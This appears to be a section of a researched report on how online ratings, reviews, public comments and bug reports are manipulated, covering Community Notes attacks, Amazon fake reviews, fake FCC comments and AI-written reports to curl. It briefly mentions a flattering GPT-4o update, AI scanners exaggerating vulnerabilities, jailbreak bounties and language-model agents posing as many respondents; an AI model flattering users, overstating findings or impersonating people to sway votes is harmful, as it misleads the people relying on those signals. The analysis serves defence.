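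Verasight checks its members' phone numbers and locations, according to its paper *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025). Prolific advertises participants whose identity it has checked. These two companies had the lowest failure rates in Zhang and colleagues' study, and the researchers say the better platforms' enrolment procedures seem to prevent anyone from launching many agents at once.

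An identity check makes it harder for one person to open 1,000 accounts, but it doesn't establish who uses an account afterwards. The pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text took place on Prolific, so its identity checks evidently don't show who, or what, wrote each answer. Westwood makes the same point about checking a person's face or driving licence at the start of a survey. He also warns that people may not want to identify themselves before answering sensitive questions. Someone reporting a dangerous fault in an employer's AI system might be reluctant too.

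Identity checks can make data worse by turning away honest people. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three ways of removing fraudulent respondents. One of them, keeping only people whose details matched a list of registered voters, increased the polls' error because it removed genuine respondents. Anyone who has never registered to vote would fail such a check, and someone who had recently moved might too. If those people's opinions differ from other respondents', the check introduces a new bias while removing the one caused by fraud.

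Proof-of-personhood schemes try to verify that each account belongs to a different human being without recording who that person is. The best known is World, co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman. It scans a person's irises with a metal sphere, checks that nobody has registered the same irises before, and issues a digital ID. *Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, describes how such an ID could work more generally. An issuer gives each person only one, which they can use on different websites without the sites being able to link their visits.

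A scheme like this would stop one person from voting as 1,000 people, but not from letting an agent vote with their ID. Adler and colleagues accept that some people would hand over their IDs. It would also exclude people who live far from a scanner, can't provide the required documents or don't want a company to scan their eyes. Regulators in several places, including Spain and Hong Kong, have ordered World to stop collecting iris scans.

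People already buy and sell accounts registered to others. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found people trading Mechanical Turk worker IDs on Facebook. He also found that many respondents who looked like bots were people in other countries with poor English trying to earn money from surveys. In 2023, journalists reported that verified World accounts were on sale for about $30 or less, some from people in poor countries who had sold their iris scans.

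Even so, a higher price per account helps. The 900 accounts in the earlier Arena example would cost $900 at $1 each and $27,000 at $30. The higher total would deter someone hoping to win a few thousand dollars on a bet, though a large company could still afford it. But if each account had a daily limit instead of a lifetime one, 30 accounts used for a month would be enough, and the cost would fall back to $900.

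Renting accounts also brings back the risk of involving other people, which AI agents would otherwise remove. The manipulator has to find and pay the owners, and the payments leave records like those that helped investigators in the share-price cases. An owner could take the money and report the scheme, or rent the same account to several buyers, whose activity might expose them all.

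## Community Notes: a voting rule built to resist organised groups

Login rules, vote limits and identity checks are meant to stop one person from voting many times. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), also limits what a large group of like-minded voters can achieve, whether its members are real or fake. Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if enough raters "from different points of view" find it helpful.

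Twitter began testing the system in 2021, and its staff described the aggregation rule in *Birdwatch* (2022). According to Meta's *Community Notes*, Facebook, Instagram and Threads now use such notes instead of outside fact-checking organisations.

### How the rule separates quality from viewpoint

X counts a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. A program predicts each rating with this formula:

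predicted rating = overall mean + rater leniency + note quality + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

Leniency is how generous a rater is compared with other raters. Each viewpoint is a number above or below zero. If the rater's and the note's viewpoints have the same sign, their product is positive and raises the prediction; otherwise it lowers the prediction.

The program estimates raters' viewpoints from a table of who gave which rating to which note, without any data on their politics. It searches for the values that bring its predictions closest to the actual ratings. It repeats this every hour for about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, according to Laprevotte (2026) in *Needs More Ratings*. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) note in *Gaming Consensus* that the viewpoint it finds typically corresponds to political orientation.

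Suppose the overall mean and every rater's leniency are both 0.17, which is about average for X. Left-wing raters have a viewpoint of −0.5 and right-wing raters have +0.5. Two notes have 100 ratings each.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing raters who found it helpful | 90 of 90 | 40 of 50 |
| Right-wing raters who found it helpful | 0 of 10 | 40 of 50 |
| All raters who found it helpful | 90% | 80% |
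| Note viewpoint | −1 | 0 |
| Note quality | 0.16 | 0.46 |

Note A would win a simple vote. To fit its ratings, the formula must predict 1 for left-wing raters and 0 for right-wing ones. A note viewpoint of −1 adds 0.5 for left-wing raters and subtracts 0.5 for right-wing ones, so the other terms must add up to 0.5. The mean and leniency supply 0.34, which leaves 0.16 for quality. Another thousand left-wing supporters would not raise that score, because the formula already predicts their ratings perfectly. The two sides agree about note B, so its viewpoint is zero and quality accounts for the remaining 0.46.

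The real calculation also pulls every value towards zero, so that a few ratings can't produce an extreme score. Laprevotte shows that this has the same effect on quality as adding about nine ratings of zero. Note B's quality therefore drops to 0.42. With only 20 ratings in the same proportions, it would be 0.32.

If 50 left-wing raters all find a note helpful and no right-wing rater has judged it, either quality or viewpoint could explain the ratings. The calculation attributes more of the support to viewpoint because the pull on quality is five times as strong as the pull on viewpoint. The note's quality comes out at 0.27, and would stay below 0.30 however many more left-wing supporters the note gained.

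Under the main rule, a note appears only if its quality is at least 0.40 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5. Note B meets both conditions and note A meets neither. X also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side, and it raises the quality threshold to 0.50 if many raters cite problems such as unreliable sources. X can reverse its decision until a note is two weeks old. Since November 2025, a second scoring program has also been able to publish notes with fewer ratings.

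### Accurate notes that arrive late

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), of the Community Notes team, summarise the evidence on the accuracy and effects of notes in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. In a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines, 97% were entirely accurate. In other studies, reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. Accuracy may be lower on subjects with less scientific literature for volunteers to check.

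Most published notes appear too late to have their full effect. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an average delay of 26 hours. About 80% of the engagement with a post has typically happened by the time a note appears, according to research that Laprevotte cites. If reposts follow the same pattern, cutting the remaining 20% by 46% prevents only about 9% of all reposts.

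X never shows most notes. It showed about 8% of those written up to January 2025, and 11% of the 857,256 written between November 2025 and August 2026. Many of the rest presumably didn't deserve to appear, but Truong and colleagues cite a study in which 74% of misleading posts with accurate notes never displayed them.

Part of the problem is a shortage of ratings. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that had passed the other main checks in his version of the algorithm. A third would reach a quality of 0.40 if they kept getting the same kind of ratings. But among the older notes in this group, 44% received no more ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

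Requiring agreement also makes the system less useful on divisive subjects, because an accurate correction can fail when one side does not want to see it. In October 2026, NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sources, found that 93.1% of the false claims it examined about the US midterm elections had no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

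### Blocking a note

A group that can't get its own notes published may still block other people's. Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. When about 20% of the raters rejected every helpful note from one side, none of that side's helpful notes appeared, while the other side's were unaffected. When the honest raters were also biased or polarised, as few as 5% of raters could block 90% of the notes they targeted.

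X drops raters if more than a third of their ratings conflict with the eventual decisions. In the simulation this worked against small groups but failed when about 12% of raters rejected helpful notes of every kind, because their votes had begun to change the decisions. The filters that remove unusual raters from chatbot training data have a similar weakness.

On the real site, 5% of raters would be more than 50,000 people, but far fewer can block a single note. Laprevotte simulated attacks on 10,000 published notes and 10,000 unpublished ones, using accounts with established viewpoints. The table shows how often the attackers succeeded.

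| Accounts used | Published notes blocked | Unpublished notes promoted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.4% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 66.4% | 4.0% |
| 20 | 92.6% | 66.5% |

Blocking is easier because many published notes barely pass the 0.40 quality threshold. Their median quality in Laprevotte's version of the algorithm was 0.416, so one hostile rating could push a note below the threshold. The real success rates are probably lower, because his version leaves out several of X's filters and X lets some published notes stay up until their quality falls below 0.39.

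Laprevotte proposes a second way for notes to qualify. X would publish a note if the evidence for it was at least as strong as the evidence for five already published notes, on eight measures such as the weight of support and opposition from each side. The note would also have to pass with one extra, strongly hostile rating. Adding this to the existing rule made notes harder to block but easier to promote. One account could block only 5.6% of published notes, but five accounts could promote 17.7% of unpublished ones, up from 4.0%.

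Columbia Journalism Review describes a possible real case. Shadow of Ezra, a channel on the messaging app Telegram, asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as not helpful. The note had qualified for display about three hours after a volunteer proposed it, and lost that status after about 24 hours. Researchers found at least 20 other such appeals by this channel and another.

The timing suggests that the appeal worked but doesn't prove it, because notes often attract more hostile ratings once they are public. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that ratings polarised after notes appeared, and that the data could not separate coordinated manipulation from individual bias or ordinary partisan disagreement.

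### Accounts that pretend to disagree

The rule assumes that people with opposite voting histories are independent. Selvam and colleagues tested what happens when one actor creates both histories. They simulated 100 accounts, each of which rated 100 existing notes as someone with an assigned viewpoint would. When they reran the algorithm, it placed the accounts across a range from −0.4 to 0.4. If accounts from both ends of this range then support the same note, the algorithm treats their support as agreement between opponents.

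The researchers calculated how many ratings such accounts would need to get recent notes published. Fewer than ten were enough for 7% of notes with below-median quality, or 10.7% if the accounts could reach more extreme viewpoints. For all notes below the 0.40 threshold, the figures were 27% and 32%. No note with a quality below −0.05 could be published with fewer than ten ratings, so the method works best on mediocre notes.

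They put the cost at about $30 per note, nearly all of it for ten phone numbers at $3 a month. This leaves out the work of building the accounts' rating histories. At their price of five cents per rating, 100 ratings from each of ten accounts would add $50. The accounts must also be at least six months old. A manipulator could lower the cost per note by using the same accounts on many notes, but this would make the connection between the accounts easier to detect.

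Selvam and colleagues also found that an unhelpful rating can raise a note's quality score. In the earlier example, 50 left-wing supporters gave a note a quality of 0.27. If someone on the far left, with a viewpoint of −1, rates it as unhelpful, its quality rises to 0.33. The formula extends the drop in support on the far left into a trend across all viewpoints, as if people on the right would like the note more. The requirement for four helpful ratings from each side would still keep this note off the site.

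Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes, and X introduced a new defence before they published. X already asked some contributors to rate notes it chose for them. It now recalculates a note's quality using only the ratings it requested, and blocks the note if the result differs too much from the original. If X asked a random 1% of raters about each note, a manipulator would need about 100 times as many accounts to get the same number of requested ratings. That would raise the cost to roughly $3,000, although this calculation does not measure how well the defence performs.

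X has other safeguards that the simulation left out. X looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in the same way, and checks whether a note would still pass without the most active 0.1% of raters. These safeguards should work better against someone who manipulates many notes than against someone who targets only one.

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers' AI programs write notes, while people's ratings still decide which ones appear. Before raters see a new program's notes, X checks its 50 latest. At least 95% of the links must work, for example, and at least 98% of the notes must pass a test for abuse. X then sets a daily limit based on how often the program's notes succeed. A net success rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500, so a developer can't easily flood the system with bad notes.

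The most productive AI writer is X's own Community Writer. In June 2026, it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that appeared, while using only 22% of the ratings. It saves raters' time partly by deleting notes that, after a few ratings, seem likely to fail. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026), a researcher who built her own AI note writer reports that X runs all six AI writers that dominate the system.

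AI has greatly increased the supply of notes. The number that appear each day rose by 86% in about a year, and 42% of posts with a published note have only AI-written ones. But a company that writes over half of the published notes has a lot of influence over what gets corrected, because raters can only approve or reject notes that someone has written. The limits based on success also give developers a reason to avoid divisive posts, where both sides are less likely to agree.

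Evidence on the quality of AI notes is mixed. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) field-tested one AI writer and found that 13% of its notes qualified for display, compared with 18% of human notes. The AI's notes came later and received fewer ratings, which the algorithm penalises, so the gap doesn't show that they were worse.

Community Notes ratings also feed into AI training. The Community Writer includes CN Grok, a version of X's chatbot trained on data about which notes people found helpful. If fake accounts got enough slanted notes published, the model might learn to write similar notes.

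### Using the rule for feedback on AI models

The rule would be most useful to AI developers on questions where people divide along stable lines. For example, a developer who wants a chatbot to explain gun control fairly could show the same answers to people with different politics and train the model on those that both sides rate highly. A campaign by one side would then mostly change the answers' viewpoint scores. Rejecting nine answers out of ten would do little harm, because the model can write more. The rule would be dangerous for fault reports, since a report may be correct even if few people support it.

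The formula would not work on most existing feedback on AI models, because it needs several people to rate the same thing and each person to rate many things. ChatGPT users mostly rate answers in private conversations, so nobody else can rate the same answer. Arena's visitors judge the same models, but the average visitor has cast too few votes for the formula to estimate their viewpoint. In their simulation, Truong and colleagues included only raters with at least ten ratings.

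The division between raters also has to be relevant to the question. People on the left and right may enjoy flattery equally, so the rule could have given high scores to the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. The rule would also do little to help nurses who notice an outdated dose, because they are a minority on both sides. A developer might prefer to look for agreement between experts and other users, but the program finds whatever division best explains the ratings. Selvam and colleagues warn that adding more viewpoint dimensions could make the program pick up differences in writing style or humour instead.

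AI agents would make the rule's main weakness worse. An actor who wants to imitate both sides needs many accounts with long, consistent histories, and Westwood's survey program has shown that a language model can maintain an invented identity cheaply. Requested ratings are a better defence against this, and a developer could use them without the viewpoint formula. If the developer chose raters at random, as survey companies do with their panels, a manipulator could not concentrate fake accounts on one answer. This works only if enough honest users respond when asked and accounts are too expensive for anyone to own a large share of them.

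## Fake reviews, public comments and bug reports

A fake account on X takes little more than a phone number to create. A convincing fake review on Amazon costs more, because the site marks a review as a "verified purchase" only if the reviewer bought the product there. Some sellers cover that cost by recruiting people on Facebook to buy a product and give it five stars, then refunding the price.

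### What bought reviews do for a product

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, observed this trade directly, whereas most earlier studies had to guess which reviews were fake. Their research assistants joined private Facebook groups, picked sellers' posts roughly at random and found the products on Amazon. Between October 2019 and June 2020 they identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were buying reviews. On a typical day in 2020 the researchers could find 23 such groups, averaging 16,000 members each.

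They also calculated how many extra sales a review must bring in to pay for itself, with every quantity on the right expressed as a share of the price:

break-even sales = (1 − margin + sales tax + PayPal fee + commission) / (margin − commission)

A seller whose $25 product costs $15 to make has a margin of 40%. Amazon's commission is 8%, and tax and PayPal's fee add about 9.5%. A fake review costs this seller $19.37, and each later sale to an ordinary customer earns $8, so the review pays for itself after 2.4 sales. If the product cost $20 to make, the review would pay for itself after 8.1 sales. Fake reviews are therefore a better investment for sellers of cheaply made goods.

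The sellers in these groups bought only positive reviews. Each negative review of a rival's $25 product would cost the attacker about $27, since the attacker would get none of the purchase price back. The customers the rival lost might also go to a third seller. The purchase requirement seems to protect sellers from sabotage better than it protects customers from self-promotion.

After a seller began recruiting paid reviewers, the product's average weekly rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, and the number of new reviews nearly doubled. Sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20, but some of those buyers were the paid reviewers, and many sellers cut prices or advertised more at the same time.

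Amazon made a fairer comparison possible in mid-March 2020, when it deleted far more reviews than usual. As a result, 74 products whose sellers had just started recruiting reviewers got little benefit. The researchers compared them with similar products whose sellers had recruited at other times, using Amazon's sales rank, where a lower number means more sales. The rank number rose by 22% for the 74 products and fell by 16% for the others. The researchers put the difference at 45.5%, but their coefficient of −0.375 on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a 31% reduction in the rank number. Because the comparison group was so small, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 45%.

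The benefit of buying fake reviews didn't last. Average ratings fell from 4.4 to 4.1 stars in the eight weeks after sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, according to He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio's shorter account, *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*. Among products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when the buying began, more than 20% of ratings were one-star two months after it ended. This evidence counts against some economists' suggestion that fake reviews might mainly help good new products get noticed.

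Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of these products' reviews. The median delay was 53 days, while the median recruitment campaign lasted six, so a seller could profit before the reviews disappeared. The purchase label appeared on 98% of the deleted reviews and 96% of those that stayed, so it did little to distinguish the two groups.

### Catching sellers through shared reviewers

A seller can easily ask for a detailed review in natural English, but will have more trouble finding reviewers who don't also work for other sellers. Suppose 1,000 products each get 50 reviews from a pool of 5,000 paid reviewers. Any two products will have 0.5 reviewers in common on average, so each product will have about 500 overlaps with the other 999. If the reviews came from 5 million ordinary customers, each product would have about 0.5 overlaps in total.

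He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, used this pattern to look for the sellers. They linked two products whenever the same person had reviewed both. The two most useful measures were the clustering coefficient, which shows how often a product's neighbours are also linked to each other, and eigenvector centrality, which is high for products linked to other well-connected products. The researchers trained a program on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest.

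| Evidence used | Buyers caught | Other products wrongly flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | 80% | 16% | 0.89 |
| Ratings, timing and similar details | 75% | 14% | 0.87 |
| Review text | 56% | 7% | 0.86 |
| Images | 34% | 21% | 0.59 |
| All of these | 83% | 12% | 0.93 |

AUC is the chance that the program rates a randomly chosen buyer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen other product, so 0.5 is guesswork. By that measure, shared reviewers are only slightly better evidence than text. The text version caught far fewer buyers partly because it flagged products less readily, and it also flagged fewer other products. The better reason to use shared reviewers is that a seller can reword a review for free, but can avoid overlaps only by finding new people outside the market each time.

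False accusations would be a bigger problem on Amazon itself than in the study, where over a third of the products had bought reviews. Suppose 5% of 10,000 products have bought reviews. The shared-reviewer program would catch about 400 of those 500 products and wrongly flag about 1,530 of the other 9,500. The true rate of wrongful flags may be lower, because some of the comparison products may have bought reviews without the researchers noticing. Even so, Amazon would need more evidence before punishing anyone severely. The researchers favour moving suspected products down the search results. A ban would do more harm to an innocent seller, and it would give sellers a reason to buy fake reviews for their rivals.

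People outside Amazon can also look for these patterns, using only public data. The method in *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (2026) found 92.2% of a set of known recruited reviewers. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 involved products that researchers had separately seen in Facebook recruitment groups. Extrapolating the method to Amazon's 2023 reviews suggests that about one in eight verified five-star reviews came from coordinated recruitment.

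### The FTC rule on reviews

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has had a specific rule against buying or selling fake reviews since 21 October 2024. According to National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026), the rule also bans rewards given only for positive reviews, undisclosed reviews by company insiders, and trade in fake followers or likes. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm KJK (2026).

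The penalty is large compared with what a fake review earns. If a $19 review brings in ten extra sales at $8 each, the seller gains about $61. Buying the review would therefore lose money on average if the chance of paying the full penalty were above about 0.1%. Sellers abroad may well face a lower chance than that. Using US trademark records, He and colleagues identified the sellers of some products, and 84% of those products belonged to sellers in China.

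The FTC made little use of the rule at first. By December 2025 it had alleged a violation in only one case, against a company called Growth Cave, according to DLA Piper (2025). On 22 December it sent warning letters to ten companies but did not name them publicly, according to Inside Privacy. The FTC objected to practices such as paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family.

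In April 2026 the FTC announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement that was supposed to make children taller. The agency alleged that employees had posted fake reviews and that the company had used fake social-media profiles to praise itself. In May the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, alleging that it had invented local repair businesses and given them five-star reviews.

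Two later FTC cases also involved reviews, though they may not have been brought under this rule. In October a court halted the business of Digital Forensics Corporation, which the FTC accuses of using deceptive reviews to sell help to victims of sextortion, according to Newsroom America. In November the clothing retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million. Newsroom America lists several complaints against SHEIN, including suppressed negative reviews and broken shipping promises, so the total does not show how much the FTC would seek for false ratings alone.

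The rule lets the FTC pursue the company that benefits from fake reviews, which is more practical than pursuing thousands of reviewers who each earned a refund. It would presumably cover an AI developer that bought reviews for its chatbot app. It is less clear whether a vote on Arena counts as a review.

### Fake comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites, or charging companies for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments. In 2021 New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to Arbel (2021).

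The industry group Broadband for America had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated over 8.5 million of the fake comments, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. That is about 49 cents each. Lead generators, firms that collect people's details for marketing, did the work. According to WBFO (2021), James said that marketing companies had lured people to websites with freebies, then used their identities and made up their responses.

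On the other side, a 19-year-old college student who favoured net neutrality used software to submit another 7.7 million fake comments, almost as many as a $4.2 million campaign had produced. Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?* attributes the remaining fake comments to unknown sources.

It was already clear in 2017 that many comments were false, partly because people found their names on comments they had never agreed to. To find out who had paid for the false comments, James's investigators had to look outside the comment system, at emails, invoices and bank records. Similarly, brokers' records in the share-price cases provided information that was missing from the posts.

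Three lead generators (Fluent, React2Media and Opt-Intelligence) agreed in 2021 to pay a total of $4.4 million, slightly more than the campaign had cost. Three more firms settled for $615,000 in 2023. James did not penalise the broadband companies that had funded the campaign. Her report found no evidence that they were directly involved in the fraud or had direct knowledge of it, according to *AG Report* (Today's General Counsel, 2021). An AI developer that paid a marketing agency to improve its model's ranking could also avoid a penalty if the agency hired someone else to do the voting.

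The fake comments may not have changed the decision, because US agencies are supposed to weigh the arguments in comments rather than count how many people made them. A million copies of one argument add nothing to it. But the fake comments made the roughly four million genuine ones harder to find. Language models could make this problem worse by giving every fake comment a different argument.

### Machine-written reports at curl

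Staff can test whether a bug report is true, but testing takes time. curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, relies on strangers to report security flaws. Until the end of January 2026, it ran a bug bounty, paying for reports of real flaws.

Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described the work of assessing security reports in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). A team of seven was receiving three or four reports a week. Each took hours or days to assess and usually involved several people, and most did not identify a security problem.

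Language models made it easy to write a report that looked worth investigating. According to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*, the vast majority of the AI-generated reports were nonsense, and Stenberg hoped that ending payments would remove some of the incentive to send them. The project also threatened to ban and publicly ridicule people who wasted its time, according to mjtsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Most senders presumably wanted money and weren't trying to mislead curl about its security, but someone who wanted to hide a flaw could create the same burden on purpose.

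It is hard to tell how much ending payments helped. In late February, Stenberg (2026) said in *curl security moves again* that the number of reports had dropped substantially. But curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a platform for security reports, to GitHub, and some senders may not have found the new address. Curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports.

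Reports then arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, but nonsense reports had almost disappeared. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), about 15–16% of reports identified a real vulnerability, similar to the share before AI-written reports became common. Maintainers of many other projects told him they were seeing the same trend. This suggests that better AI models explain much of the improvement, and that curl might have seen some of it even if it had kept paying.

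The number of reports kept growing even without payment. By May, curl was getting more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. For several days in October, it got about ten a day (Stenberg's weekly email, 24 October 2026). If each report took four hours of one person's time, ten a day would occupy five people full-time.

Some people advised Stenberg to ignore anything written with AI. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he replied that every one of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent. Rejecting them all would have meant missing every real vulnerability among them. Even in January, when most AI-generated reports were nonsense, he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted ones that had led to fixes. In a talk covered in *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026),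 Stenberg said that language models can find flaws that other tools have missed.

AI-generated bug reports still tend to be exaggerated. In November a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) says the team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found nothing wrong in three cases. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the flaw it described. In an earlier test, Anthropic's Mythos model reported five "confirmed" flaws in curl, and the team accepted one, according to mjtsai.

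In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg announced that from 26 October people should report flaws of low or medium severity in public. This lets more people help assess them, but also gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them. Reports of more serious flaws stay private. curl also now lets each contributor have only two proposed code changes open at once. The limit applies to everyone, so nobody has to work out whether AI wrote the code.

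### Screening reports to AI developers

When OpenAI opened its security bounty in 2023, it paid for flaws in its software but not for most complaints about what its models said. It argued that these complaints were not separate bugs it could fix directly, and sent people to an unpaid reporting form. Anthropic, by contrast, offered up to $15,000 in 2024 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model past its safety rules on many subjects, but only invited researchers could take part.

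In 2025 OpenAI added a fixed test, offering $25,000 to the first approved applicant to find a single prompt that got a model to answer all ten of the company's questions about biological and chemical dangers. Staff can check a claim by running the prompt, and the company can control the number of claims by choosing whom to approve. curl had neither advantage, since anyone could send a report about any part of the software.

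These restrictions work best for dangers that a developer already knows to look for. Anthropic's own tests missed the Claude Code faults of 2026, which anyone could report. Requiring an invitation to report them would have excluded most of the people who noticed them.

An open channel could instead give priority to reports that include an example staff can run. This would work better for bugs in a programming tool than for complaints that a chatbot has become flattering, which may depend on a long private conversation. It would also reduce the number of reports less than it would have in the past. Stenberg says that producing a working example used to be a complicated part of a reporter's job and now takes "a prompt or two". A working example can still show that a fault exists, but it is no longer evidence that the sender spent much time making it.

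### Using the same defences elsewhere

Looking for links between accounts helps detect fake reviews on Amazon because sellers have to reuse reviewers. It would have revealed less about the net-neutrality comments, which carried millions of different names. Similar text can also be misleading. Stenberg says curl has received very detailed duplicate reports, which he takes as a sign that the reporters used AI. A developer who treated such reports as a coordinated campaign might discard several honest warnings about the same fault.

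Developers could copy the purchase requirement by counting ratings only from paying subscribers. A $20 monthly subscription would cost about as much as the fake review in the earlier example. But an Amazon reviewer can review a product only once, while a subscriber can rate hundreds of answers, so the cost per rating could fall to a few cents unless the developer also limited how many ratings it counted from each subscriber. The requirement would also exclude ratings from everyone who uses the free version.

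Projects could also screen reports by the reporter's reputation. Stenberg wants to be able to restrict new accounts, and expects curl to eventually need to consider how reporters have behaved on other projects. These checks would help against people who open an account to send one bad report. On Amazon, however, sellers specifically recruited people with a history of reviews.

None of the three channels required a deposit, but an invented example shows the effect one might have. Suppose a bounty pays $500 for a real vulnerability, and someone sends reports that each have a 2% chance of being right. Each report earns $10 on average. If the sender also had to deposit $50 and lost it when the report was wrong, each report would lose $39 on average. A careful reporter who is right 60% of the time would still gain an average of $280 per report. Without the bounty, the careful reporter would lose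 $20 per report on average, so a project that has stopped paying bounties would drive away the careful reporters it needs if it required this deposit.

Removing payment and charging deposits work only against senders who want the money. A company that hopes to bury a report about its own model, or to send a rival's engineers after faults that don't exist, would treat a lost deposit as a business expense. A penalty as large as the FTC's could deter it, but only if investigators could trace the reports to the company. In the net-neutrality case, tracing the comments took four years and access to the contractors' records, and the companies that had paid for the campaign still avoided a penalty.
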